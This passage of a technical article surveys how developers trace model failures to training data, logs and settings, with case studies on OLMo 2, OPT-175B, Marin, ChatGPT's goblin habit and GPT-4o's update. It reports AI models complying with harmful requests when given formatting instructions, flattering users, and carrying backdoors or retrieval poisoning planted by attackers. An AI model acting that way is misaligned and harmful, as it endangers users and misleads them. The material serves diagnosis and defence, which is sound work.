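|---|---|
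| Deleting one example at a time | Training code, settings and seed; one new run per example |
| Influence functions | The finished model and its loss function |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and the learning rate at each |
| LESS | Several checkpoints, the learning rates and the state of the Adam optimiser |
| Datamodels | Training code and settings; thousands of new runs |
| RepT | The finished model |

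A developer who saved only the final model can't run TracIn on the original training run, however good the data records are.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a failure that nobody had planted, then checked their diagnosis by retraining. They studied OLMo 2, a language model from the research institute AllenAI whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public, which is unusual.

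OLMo 2's post-training had two stages. The model learned first from example answers, in supervised fine-tuning, and then from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO made the accepted answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The developers built the dataset of 378,341 pairs automatically. They drew answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them against a rubric. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and one of the others, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

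After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user had added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused the same request without the instruction, so a safety test made up of plain harmful requests would have missed the problem. On 120 prompts with such instructions, with 100 answers to each, the 7-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time, up from close to zero before DPO. The 32-billion-parameter version gave harmful answers 25% of the time.

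Xiao and Aranguri represent each change in behaviour as a direction in the model's activations:

v(behaviour) = ā(p, r₁) − ā(p, r₀)

Here p is a prompt, r₀ is the answer from before DPO and r₁ the answer from after it. The term ā(p, r) is the average activation over the words of answer r when the pre-DPO model reads it after prompt p. They represent each training pair in the same way:

v(pair) = ā(q, r⁺) − ā(q, r⁻)

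where q is the pair's prompt, r⁺ the accepted answer and r⁻ the rejected one. This vector approximates the direction in which training on the pair pushes the model. The pair's score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. To compute it, an investigator needs the preference data and the checkpoints from before and after DPO, but not the optimiser settings.

The researchers first used the scores to look for changes they did not know about. They compared a random sample of user prompts with a random sample of training pairs and grouped those with similar scores. One group of prompts showed that the model had begun to use more bold type, another that it gave longer replies to greetings, and a third that it had begun to comply with harmful requests. In the training pairs that matched this third group, the accepted answer complied and the rejected answer refused.

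To search more closely, the researchers averaged the vectors of 150 prompts that set off the failure. Adding this average to the pre-DPO model's activations raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction, but had little effect on other requests. The vector therefore seems to capture this particular failure rather than harmfulness in general.

They then ranked all the pairs, removed the top-ranked ones or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same checkpoint. For comparison, they did the same with pairs chosen at random, by a version of LESS, or by a language model that judged how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The percentages below are rates of harmful answers. With the original data, the rate was 7.63%.

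| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | none |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| Activation vectors | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest vector scores, about 8% of the dataset, cut the harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the same pairs cut them by 78%. Swapping 30,000 random pairs cut them by 35%, so part of the 78% reduction may not depend on which pairs were swapped. Swapping also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to 68.2%, and the score fell about as far when the swapped pairs were random. Removal did not lower the score.

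The comparison between methods is less clear than the main result. When only 3,000 pairs were removed, gradients and the judge both did better than the vectors, so an investigator who wants a short list of the worst examples might prefer one of them. Removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%, which suggests that chance alone can move the rate by more than a percentage point. The published error margins don't cover this variation because they reflect differences between prompts, not training runs. The fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is much too large to attribute to chance, but chance could explain the gap between 2.86% for the vectors and 3.61% for the judge.

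The costs cover only the ranking, not the search for the 150 prompts. To find those prompts, the researchers generated 8,000 candidates and tested each with and without a formatting instruction, on the model before and after DPO. They sampled 100 answers for each combination, or 3.2 million in total. LESS used the same 150 prompts. The judge did not need them, but someone had to know beforehand to look for toxicity.

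Xiao and Aranguri also asked which of the 20 models had supplied the bad answers. They counted how many of each model's accepted answers were among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. Removing every pair that contained an answer from the four most over-represented models cut the harmful answers by 69%. When they instead scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 separate vectors, the set of four models changed slightly, and removing the pairs with those models' answers cut the harmful answers by 85%, the largest reduction in the study.

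That is weaker evidence against those four models than it appears. They had written the accepted answer in 92,622 pairs, almost a quarter of the dataset. Between 1.1% and 1.4% of their accepted answers were among the top 3,000, compared with the 0.8% expected by chance. The judge's ranking picked out four entirely different models, and removing those still cut the harmful answers by 60%. No run removed four models at random, so it is hard to tell how much the choice of models mattered.

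The mislabelled pairs may not be the root cause either. GPT-4o had graded the complying answers above the refusals, so the problem may have started with the rubric or the grader, either of which the developers could have changed. Testing this would require regrading the answers with a different rubric and repeating DPO, which Xiao and Aranguri did not do. They also applied the search to the newer OLMo 3 and found that DPO had raised the rate of harmful answers to certain role-play prompts from 39.3% to 70.0%, but they did not retrain the model to test the cause.

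### Working back from an attack

When someone has poisoned the training data on purpose, the investigator also wants to know who did it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start from a single misclassification. An attacker might have added pictures of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labelled them as speed limits, so that the finished model misreads any stop sign with such a sticker. Starting from one misread sign, the procedure has four steps:

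1. Sort the training examples into groups according to how they affect the model's parameters.
2. Make the model approximately "unlearn" one group, which is much faster than retraining without it.
3. If the model still misreads the sign, treat the group as innocent and set it aside.
4. Sort the remaining examples again and repeat until no more groups can be set aside.

Shan and colleagues tested their procedure on six kinds of attack against image classifiers and malware detectors. More than 98.4% of the examples it singled out were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Influence functions did much worse. Against a simple attack on small images, both figures were below 69%, and on a larger image collection the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues explain that poisoned examples work only as a group and each has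 little effect alone, so scores for individual examples pick up a weak signal. Their procedure needs the model, the training pipeline, all the training data and the exact input that the model got wrong. In practice, only the developer or someone the developer trusts has all of these.

The unlearning test can miss poison that an attacker has copied into two datasets, because the model still fails after unlearning either one. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a method designed with this problem in mind. It is for joint training, in which several hospitals, for instance, train one model together without sharing their records. During training, the system stores compressed gradients at several checkpoints. After a failure, it compares them with the gradient of the failure, using the cosine version of the TracIn sum. Each owner's score is the average over that owner's highest-scoring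 examples (32 worked well in several of the tests), so thousands of clean examples don't dilute the effect of a few poisoned ones. Copies held by other owners don't change an example's gradient at a given checkpoint, so spreading copies across datasets doesn't hide them.

In tests with ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious, Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that the method would rarely flag an innocent owner. Against the simplest attack, it identified at least 95% of the malicious owners. It did badly against attacks that leave the labels correct and alter the pictures only slightly. Against one of these, Witches' Brew, it identified half of the malicious owners when there was one and none when there were four. A malicious owner still always ranked first, which might be enough to decide whose data to inspect, but not to accuse anyone. Against another subtle attack, the older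 unlearning test did better.

Other researchers have extended the idea to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model locally on data they keep to themselves. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding the participants who poisoned the model.

A successful attack can involve a tiny share of the training data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack needed no more documents for the largest model than for the smallest, although the largest was trained on more than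 20 times as much text. The poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Summary statistics are therefore almost useless for ruling out this kind of poisoning. A table of data sources by percentage would round the poisoned documents to zero, and average quality scores would hardly change. Sampling is not much better. If 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. An investigator who already has an example of the failure can do better by scoring every document against it. However, the result concerns a simple backdoor and does not establish that equally few documents could cause a more complicated failure.

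### Faults in a document store

Sometimes the text responsible for a wrong answer was never in the training data. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a store of documents for those most relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write its answer. An attacker who can add documents to the store can change the answer without modifying the model.

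*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a way to find such documents. A user reports a question and the wrong answer to it. RAGForensics retrieves the five most relevant documents again and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the documents that do, retrieves replacements, and repeats the check until it has five that don't. It needs access to the documents but not to the parameters of the language model or the search program, which often belong to other companies.

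The researchers tested the system against three attacks on three question sets. It classified at least 97.4% of the documents correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of the harmless ones and missing at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attackers knew about the system and wrote documents to mislead it. The system works only against attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer. If the poison causes random errors, the answer a user reports is too weakly connected to the documents behind it for the system to identify the poisoned ones.

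The same procedure can help with ordinary accidents. The investigator can remove the flagged documents and ask the question again. If the model gives the same wrong answer, those documents were not needed to produce it, and the fault may lie in the model's training. The procedure doesn't distinguish malice from error, since an honest but outdated document can also push the model towards a wrong answer. To find out whether someone planted a document, the investigator has to check where it came from.

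### Training a model to name its sources

Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, take a different approach, in which developers prepare for the investigation during training. They give each dataset a tag and train the model on every example in two forms. One is the ordinary prompt and answer. The other has a debugging marker before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The total loss is:

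L = L(ordinary) + β L(debug)

where the two terms are the losses on the two forms and β sets how much the second one counts. Afterwards, a developer who puts the marker before a prompt gets an answer followed by a tag. Without the marker, the model answers as usual.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, covering subjects such as medical questions, invented authors, common misconceptions and hazardous knowledge. The models learned four of the datasets from example answers and the fifth through reinforcement learning. On new questions from the same datasets, both models gave the right tag about 96% of the time on average. This was only slightly better than matching the words of an answer against the training data, which was right about 94% of the time. A separate, much smaller model trained to classify answers by dataset scored about 98%. The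 tags were more useful when the researchers turned questions into multiple choice and the answer was a single letter, because they remained mostly correct while methods that had only the letter to work with did very badly.

The models could also handle finer tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors. For questions that drew on two sources, Mo and colleagues report success rates above 99%. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, no matter how many wrong tags also appeared.

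These tests check whether the model can recognise which dataset a question belongs to, not whether that dataset caused the answer. A model could tag a dangerous medical answer with its medical dataset even if it had learned the error in pretraining, in which case deleting the dataset wouldn't remove the error. A tag is a quick way to choose which dataset to investigate, but the developer still has to retrain without that dataset to test whether it was the cause. Developers also can't use the method on existing models, because they have to add the tags during training. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that a dishonest developer could train a model to give false tags.

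### Where attribution breaks down

A ranking of the training examples suspected of causing a failure can look precise and still be wrong. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on large networks. In their own tests, they fine-tuned three language models on a large set of ordinary instructions mixed with a few harmful examples, then tried to find the harmful ones. Only 6% to 23% of the 100 examples that influence functions scored highest were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for the method LESS and at least 98% for the method RepT.

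Those figures come from RepT's developers, and their measure of accuracy favours methods based on resemblance. Planted harmful examples are very different from ordinary instructions, so a method can do well by picking out examples that look like the failure, but real contamination is less distinct from the rest of the data. On OLMo 2, LESS beat Xiao and Aranguri's activation vectors when they removed only 3,000 pairs. Those vectors, like RepT, work by comparing activations. The two methods differ in detail, so this result doesn't directly contradict RepT's figures, but a high score on planted data isn't enough to decide which method an investigator should use.

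Retraining is a better test because it measures whether the behaviour changes. But if the behaviour changes after retraining without 30,000 examples, that supports the list as a whole, not any one example on it. A stricter measure, introduced in 2023 with an attribution method called TRAK, uses many models trained on random subsets of the data. Researchers add up the scores of the examples in each subset, use the totals to predict which models will show a behaviour most strongly, and compare the predicted ranking with the actual one. This tests scores across the whole dataset, not just the highest ones, but it requires too much repeated training to be practical for the largest models.

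Some failures can't be traced to a few training examples. After Xiao and Aranguri removed 30,000 pairs, OLMo 2 still gave harmful answers 2.86% of the time. The remaining pairs may each have contributed a little, or the harmful answers may partly reflect something the model learned earlier. Mo and colleagues argue that complicated behaviour usually comes from the overall make-up of one or more datasets, which is why they tag whole datasets. In such cases, the ten highest-scoring examples illustrate the cause, but deleting them would hardly help.

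Tracing a failure to particular examples is harder when a model is trained in several stages. The loss in pretraining measures how well the model predicts the next word, while the loss in DPO compares two answers, so gradients from the two stages are not on a common scale. Mo and colleagues cite research in which attribution scores became unstable when the objective and the mixture of data changed between stages. An investigator can avoid the problem by studying a single stage, as Xiao and Aranguri did, but can then trace the failure only to data from that stage. Their results show that the preference pairs brought out the harmful compliance, but not which pretraining texts had given OLMo 2 the ability to write those answers.

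Pretraining data are also far more expensive to search. At the prices Xiao and Aranguri paid per pair, scoring a billion documents would cost about $80,000 with activation vectors and about $850,000 with gradients. Their vectors also require an accepted and a rejected answer to compare, and an ordinary web page has neither. If a search did find suspicious pages, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining without them to confirm that they caused the failure.

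## What training logs, checkpoints and change records reveal

Searching the records of a training run takes a developer far less work than searching a billion training documents. The training program writes a log and saves checkpoints as it runs, and engineers usually keep a history of their code and settings. The faults an investigator can find depend on which of these records survive.

| Record | What it holds | A fault it can expose | A fault it can miss |
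|---|---|---|---|
| Loss and gradient curves | Average error and size of the gradient at each step | Training that breaks down; a sudden change in the data | Errors on a small group of cases |
| Settings | Learning rate, image size, weight of each data source | A weight of zero on dark pictures | Code that ignores the setting |
| Code versions | The programs in use on each date | A filter that drops evening frames | Old data left over from an earlier version |
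| Reward scores | The score of each answer in reinforcement learning | A reward that favours an unwanted habit | A habit learned from example answers |
| Intermediate test results | Scores at intervals during training | The point where a tested ability fell | Anything without a test |
| Checkpoints | Copies of the model | When a behaviour appeared, even if nobody tested for it then | What happened between two copies |
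| Change list between releases | What the developers altered | The candidate causes of a new fault | Which of several changes was responsible |

Errors on small groups can be hard to see in the loss curve because the loss is an average. Suppose 1% of the pedestrian examples show people at dusk, and every example has a loss of 0.2. If the loss triples on the dusk examples alone, the average rises only from 0.200 to 0.204. If the labels omit the people who are hard to see, the loss may not rise at all, because a model that misses those people matches the labels.

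### Loss spikes in OPT-175B

In 2022 Meta AI published OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and the logbook of the engineers who kept its training going. According to Glenn K. Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the training run, the logbook is 114 pages long and the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022.

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of interruption to training. Hardware failures on the 992 graphics processors led to at least 35 manual restarts, during which engineers ran diagnostic tests and took faulty machines out of service. The other interruptions were loss divergences, in which the loss rose instead of falling.

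When the loss diverged during OPT-175B's training, the log also tended to show the loss scale crashing to zero and the size of the activations in the model's last layer spiking. The loss scale is a factor by which the program multiplied the loss before computing gradients. It was needed because the run did much of its arithmetic in a 16-bit number format that rounds very small gradients to zero. The program lowered the factor whenever the gradients became too large for the format.

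The engineers restarted from a checkpoint at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations would shrink rather than keep growing. They lowered the learning rate and resumed training, and the run recovered.

This gave them a treatment but did not establish why the loss had diverged. Zhang and colleagues report only a correlation between the three signals. Resetting the loss scale cured some divergences but not all, which suggests that problems with the loss scale were often a symptom. The training software may have contributed, since a newer version reduced the pressure on the activations. The data may also have contributed, since the team had already left out parts of one text collection that tended to cause gradient spikes in a smaller model.

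### Telling one instability from another

Loss curves that look alike can have different causes, and an investigator may be able to separate them if the log includes quantities from inside the model. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) gives an example. A language model first computes a raw score yᵢ, called a logit, for each possible next word, and then turns the logits into probabilities:

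pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop all the logits from drifting together. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), the logits became very negative towards the end of training in models without weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero. Adding a small penalty, 0.0001 × (log Z)², to the loss fixed the problem. A different instability, in which scores inside the attention layers grow too large, appears earlier in training.

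An engineer who logs Z and the attention scores can tell which instability is occurring and choose the matching remedy. Raising the learning rate also reproduced the drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, so developers can test some remedies without risking a large run.

### Three faults in the Marin run

The *Marin 32B Retrospective*, from the open-source language-model project Marin, describes three faults in a single training run of a 32-billion-parameter model. The first was a series of loss spikes. For about 70,000 steps the loss recovered quickly after each one, and outside experts disagreed about whether to worry. In the log, a large gradient usually preceded a spike, and an unusually large update to the model's parameters always preceded the large gradient.

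The team therefore limited the size of the gradients, then the size of the updates, and also skipped suspicious steps. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and by step 80,000 they had become unmanageable. Restarting from that step's checkpoint with a rebuilt optimiser state gave a few thousand stable steps before the spikes returned, and switching to a different optimiser also failed.

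Finally the team took the same checkpoint and added QK-Norm, an architectural change that rescales two sets of numbers in each attention layer before the model compares them. The spikes disappeared. Since the other restarts from that checkpoint had failed, this is good evidence that the attention layers were involved. But Marin's own 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run with 70 billion had been stable without QK-Norm, so its absence was not enough to cause the spikes. Other settings might also have prevented them.

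The second fault appeared near step 190,000, when the training loss jumped to a new level and stayed there while the loss on held-out text did not change. If the model had been damaged, both should have risen. The pattern suggested that the training text had changed, although nobody had altered the mixture. Marin suspected the program that shuffled the data, which chose the example for position x by the rule:

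p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

Here N is the number of examples, a and b are fixed whole numbers, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. With N = 10, a = 3 and b = 0, the order is 0, 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7. If a is much smaller than N, the program picks neighbouring examples in succession, and a long stretch of training may consist of similar text. The team restarted from step 160,000 with a better shuffle, and the jump did not recur.

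The third fault was a very low score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model in one standard test format, but did much better in another. The training data contained the test questions without the arithmetic tags used in the first format. The model had learned the questions without the tags, so it did badly when the tags appeared.

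An investigator who read only the code history would have wrongly concluded that the test questions had been left out of the data. The team had changed the program to leave out the file containing them, but the cluster still held a copy of the data made before the change. After the team replaced the mathematics data, the score rose from 54.7% to 69.1%. The new shuffle started at the same time, so removing the questions may not account for the whole rise.

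### Comparing a run with a correct one

Some faults barely affect the training curves when they begin. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on more than a thousand processors at ByteDance in which the gradient curve triggered an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Experts spent five days switching options and swapping components but didn't find the cause. The fault was a timing error in one small program, which occasionally corrupted a few rows of a table when rare combinations of words appeared. At the first affected step, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001.

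The tool OpGuard compares a suspect run with a reference run, such as one on an older software release. At fixed points in the computation, for example after each attention layer, it reduces each run's values to a short fingerprint. It then finds the first point where the fingerprints differ, and the engineer starts looking there. For the comparison to work, engineers have to give both runs the same seed and data order and remove other harmless sources of variation.

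Zhou and colleagues report that the tool helped diagnose 20 faults in production and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. Several of them work at ByteDance, so this is partly a company's account of its own tool. The method also finds only differences in computation between runs. If both runs used the same mislabelled pictures, their fingerprints would match, and both finished models would miss people at dusk.

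### Tools that diagnose faults from training signals

Several research tools try to identify the fault without a reference run. DeepLocalize monitors training for numerical breakdowns, such as results that aren't valid numbers, and reports where they occur. *DeepFD* (2022) objects that the breakdown rarely happens where the fault is. For instance, a learning rate set too high in one line of a program might first cause an invalid number in a distant layer. *DeepDiagnosis* (2021) extends DeepLocalize's approach to eight symptoms and suggests repairs. AutoTrainer recognises five symptoms and repairs the model automatically, which can be useful even if nobody learns the exact cause.

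Other tools check a program against rules written by experts. UMLAUT has ten rules of thumb, and Neuralint has 23 rules, according to *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025).

DeepFD learns its rules from examples, in four steps:

1. Its developers insert known faults, such as an unsuitable optimiser, into training programs that work.
2. They run these programs and record features of the training, such as how the loss develops.
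3. They train three simple classifiers to predict the type of fault from those features.
4. The user runs the suspect program, and the classifiers name the likely fault and the part of the code to examine.

DeepFD can therefore identify only the types of fault that its developers inserted. On 52 faulty programs, it identified the right fault in 52% of cases, compared with 27% for the best older tool. DeepFD, DeepLocalize and UMLAUT were better at detecting that something was wrong, which they did in 69% to 96% of cases.

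Those figures come from DeepFD's developers. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compared four tools on a separate set of real and artificial faults. DeepFD again did best, followed by Neuralint and UMLAUT, while DeepDiagnosis did relatively poorly. All four tools missed many of the faults.

An earlier scoring rule counted a tool as wrong if it named a different repair from the one in the answer key. The tools scored better, sometimes much better, when the researchers also accepted other changes that repaired the program equally well. One failure can have several effective repairs, so the stricter scores understate how useful the tools are to someone who only wants a working program.

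A high score can also be meaningless. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), which presents a competing tool, found that UMLAUT reported a faulty activation function (the simple formula that a network applies to the numbers in each layer) for every program tested. UMLAUT therefore caught every fault of this type, but users couldn't tell from its warning whether a program actually had the fault.

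All of these tools check for signs that a whole training run has gone badly. The pedestrian model may have trained smoothly and reached a high average score. If so, they would probably not detect its weakness at dusk.

### Finding a cause by changing one setting at a time

*BugDoc*, by Lourenço, Freire and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that searches the history of a whole pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw data into a result. In one case that motivated the tool, a software company's sales forecasts dropped sharply. After a long investigation, staff found that an outside supplier had changed a data feed from monthly to weekly figures. The training code contained no error, so a search limited to it would have missed the cause.

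BugDoc treats each program as a black box. It uses the record of earlier runs to guess which settings cause the failure, then starts new runs to test the guess. Its simplest method, Shortcut, starts with a run that failed and a run that worked. It replaces the failing run's settings with the working run's, one at a time, and does a new run after each change. It keeps the replacement if the new run still fails. If the new run works, the old setting was part of the cause, so Shortcut puts it back.

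In this invented example, a pedestrian model fails if it misses too many people at dusk:

| Run | Data version | Image width | Learning rate | Code release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing run | 7 | 320 | 0.01 | B | fails |
| Working run | 5 | 640 | 0.001 | A | works |
| Test 1 | 5 | 320 | 0.01 | B | fails, so keep data version 5 |
| Test 2 | 5 | 640 | 0.01 | B | works, so go back to width 320 |
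| Test 3 | 5 | 320 | 0.001 | B | fails, so keep 0.001 |
| Test 4 | 5 | 320 | 0.001 | A | works, so go back to release B |

Only two of the failing run's settings are left, width 320 and release B. The model fails when they occur together, perhaps because release B shrinks each picture a second time. Four tests were enough to find this pair, although four settings with two values each allow 16 combinations.

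The shortcut can miss a cause if the failing run has two and either is enough to make it fail. Suppose the labels in data version 7 and the width of 320 would each make the model fail. Test 1 removes the bad labels, but the model still fails because of the width, so the method rules out the data. A developer who then corrected only the width in the original run would still see the model fail because of the labels.

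BugDoc has a second method, based on decision trees, that can find causes such as "learning rate above 0.005". The number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with the number of settings, though Lourenço and colleagues say this rarely happens. When the cause is a dataset, another procedure runs the pipeline on parts of the data to find the faulty portion. These methods suit pipelines that finish in minutes or hours. A developer can't repeat a language model's pretraining for every setting. Even with a small model, the random seed can change the result, so each test may need several runs.

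### Searching the checkpoints for the moment of change

Checkpoints let an investigator test for a behaviour that nobody thought of during training. Ai2's *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints* used saved copies of the institute's 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to study an unstable run afterwards. The analysis identified two possible causes: shrinking values in the layer that represents words and extreme values emerging in the early layers.

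An investigator can find out when a behaviour began by testing only a few checkpoints. Suppose a developer saved 1,024 checkpoints and the last one shows the behaviour. The investigator tests the one in the middle. If it shows the behaviour, the change happened in the first half of training, and otherwise in the second half. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to find the first checkpoint with the behaviour (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The investigator can then look at the data, settings and code in use just before that checkpoint was saved.

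Each test has to be reliable, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If a language model shows the behaviour in 5% of its answers, the chance of not seeing it in n independent answers is 0.95ⁿ. A test with 59 answers therefore has about a 95% chance of detecting the behaviour. If the behaviour began so early that all ten checkpoints tested have it, the chance of detecting it in every one is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 104 answers per test, that chance rises to about 95%.

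Seeing the behaviour once is also a poor criterion if the model sometimes showed it before the change. A model that misbehaves in 1% of its answers has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in 59 answers. In that case, the investigator has to estimate the rate at each checkpoint and choose a threshold, which requires sampling more answers.

A binary search for the checkpoint where a behaviour began is reliable only if the behaviour persists once it appears. If it appears at checkpoint 200, fades at 300 and returns at 700, the first test, at 512, finds nothing. The search then moves to later checkpoints and ends at 700, missing the earlier episode. Testing every fiftieth checkpoint first would reveal it. If the behaviour grows slowly throughout training, it has no single starting point, and the result depends on the threshold for counting it as present. Early checkpoints of a language model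 may also be unable to follow the test's instructions, so a harmful tendency could be present before the test can detect it.

Knowing when a behaviour appeared doesn't identify its cause, because several things may have changed in the same interval, or the model may have learned something earlier that only a later stage brought out. To test a possible cause, the investigator can restart training from the last checkpoint before the behaviour appeared and change one factor, which takes much less compute than training from the beginning. Xiao and Aranguri did this with OLMo 2, repeating only the preference stage.

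### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) gives an unusually complete diagnosis of a harmless failure. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, without any drop in test scores or spike in training curves.

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins and gremlins. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

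The habit became much more noticeable after GPT-5.4, and staff looked at where it occurred. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called "Nerdy". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, they contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

The usage data narrowed the possible explanations to two. The Nerdy system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world, might have been enough to make the model mention goblins, or training might have taught it to do so.

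To examine the training, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing answers to the same task mattered because the words might have been more common in tasks where high scores were easy to get.

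The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it did not explain why the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. Staff therefore tracked the mentions during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose together, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably spread from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

A feedback loop could have strengthened the habit. Developers sometimes reuse a model's answers as examples in later training, so any habit in those answers enters the training data. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further checks also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

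OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt to suppress these mentions.

The increase in GPT-5.5 suggests that the Nerdy prompt was not the only cause. There is strong evidence that the reward contributed, because the audit showed that it favoured the words and the tracking showed how their use spread. But OpenAI has not reported training the same model with and without the reward, so it's unclear how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

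### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A year earlier, an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users was a more serious failure and was diagnosed less completely. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it saw that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt as a quick remedy. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's explanation for GPT‑4o's sycophancy changed within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, instead suspected a combination of changes involving memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, but called this an "early assessment". It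 also had some evidence that memory could make flattery worse in particular cases, but none that it did so broadly.

Before release, the automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. A user test of this kind is a poor check for flattery, since people may well prefer a model that flatters them. No test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive.

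The goblins were easier to investigate than the flattery because staff could count a word, find it in the logs and compare the scores of answers with and without it. Flattery has no such marker, so someone has to judge each answer in context. OpenAI wrote both accounts about its own products, and no independent investigator has checked either against the training records.

If the old version of GPT-4o flattered users less when OpenAI restored it, the fault lay in the update and not in how people were using ChatGPT that week. But the rollback removed every change at once, so it could not show which ones had caused the flattery. OpenAI has not published a comparison of versions trained with different combinations of the changes.

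## Telling faults of data from faults of architecture

To separate two suspected causes, such as two of the changes in the GPT-4o update, a developer has to change each one alone and then both together. This is counterfactual retraining in what statisticians call a two-by-two factorial design.

Suppose the developer of the pedestrian model suspects both the data, which include few dusk pictures, and the architecture, which takes in small images. The developer trains four models and measures the share of people at dusk that each one misses. The rates are invented:

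| | Old architecture | New architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 12% | 10% |
| New data | 8% | 3% |

Together the two changes remove 9 points of error. If the developer changes the data first, error falls from 12 to 8 and then to 3, so the data account for 4 points and the architecture for 5. If the developer changes the architecture first, error falls from 12 to 10 and then to 3, so the architecture accounts for only 2 points and the data for 7. Both calculations are correct, but whether a team mainly blames the data or the architecture depends on which it changed first.

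They disagree because the changes interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the other. If the changes worked independently, their separate gains of 4 and 2 points would add up, and the last model would miss 6% of people. It misses 3%. Write e for the error rate, with a first subscript for the data and a second for the architecture (0 for old, 1 for new):

interaction = (e₀₀ − e₁₁) − (e₀₀ − e₁₀) − (e₀₀ − e₀₁) = 9 − 4 − 2 = 3

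Three of the nine points appear only when the developer both adds dusk pictures and raises the resolution. Perhaps a distant person covers too few pixels in a low-resolution image for the model to learn much from the extra pictures.

### Dividing up the interaction

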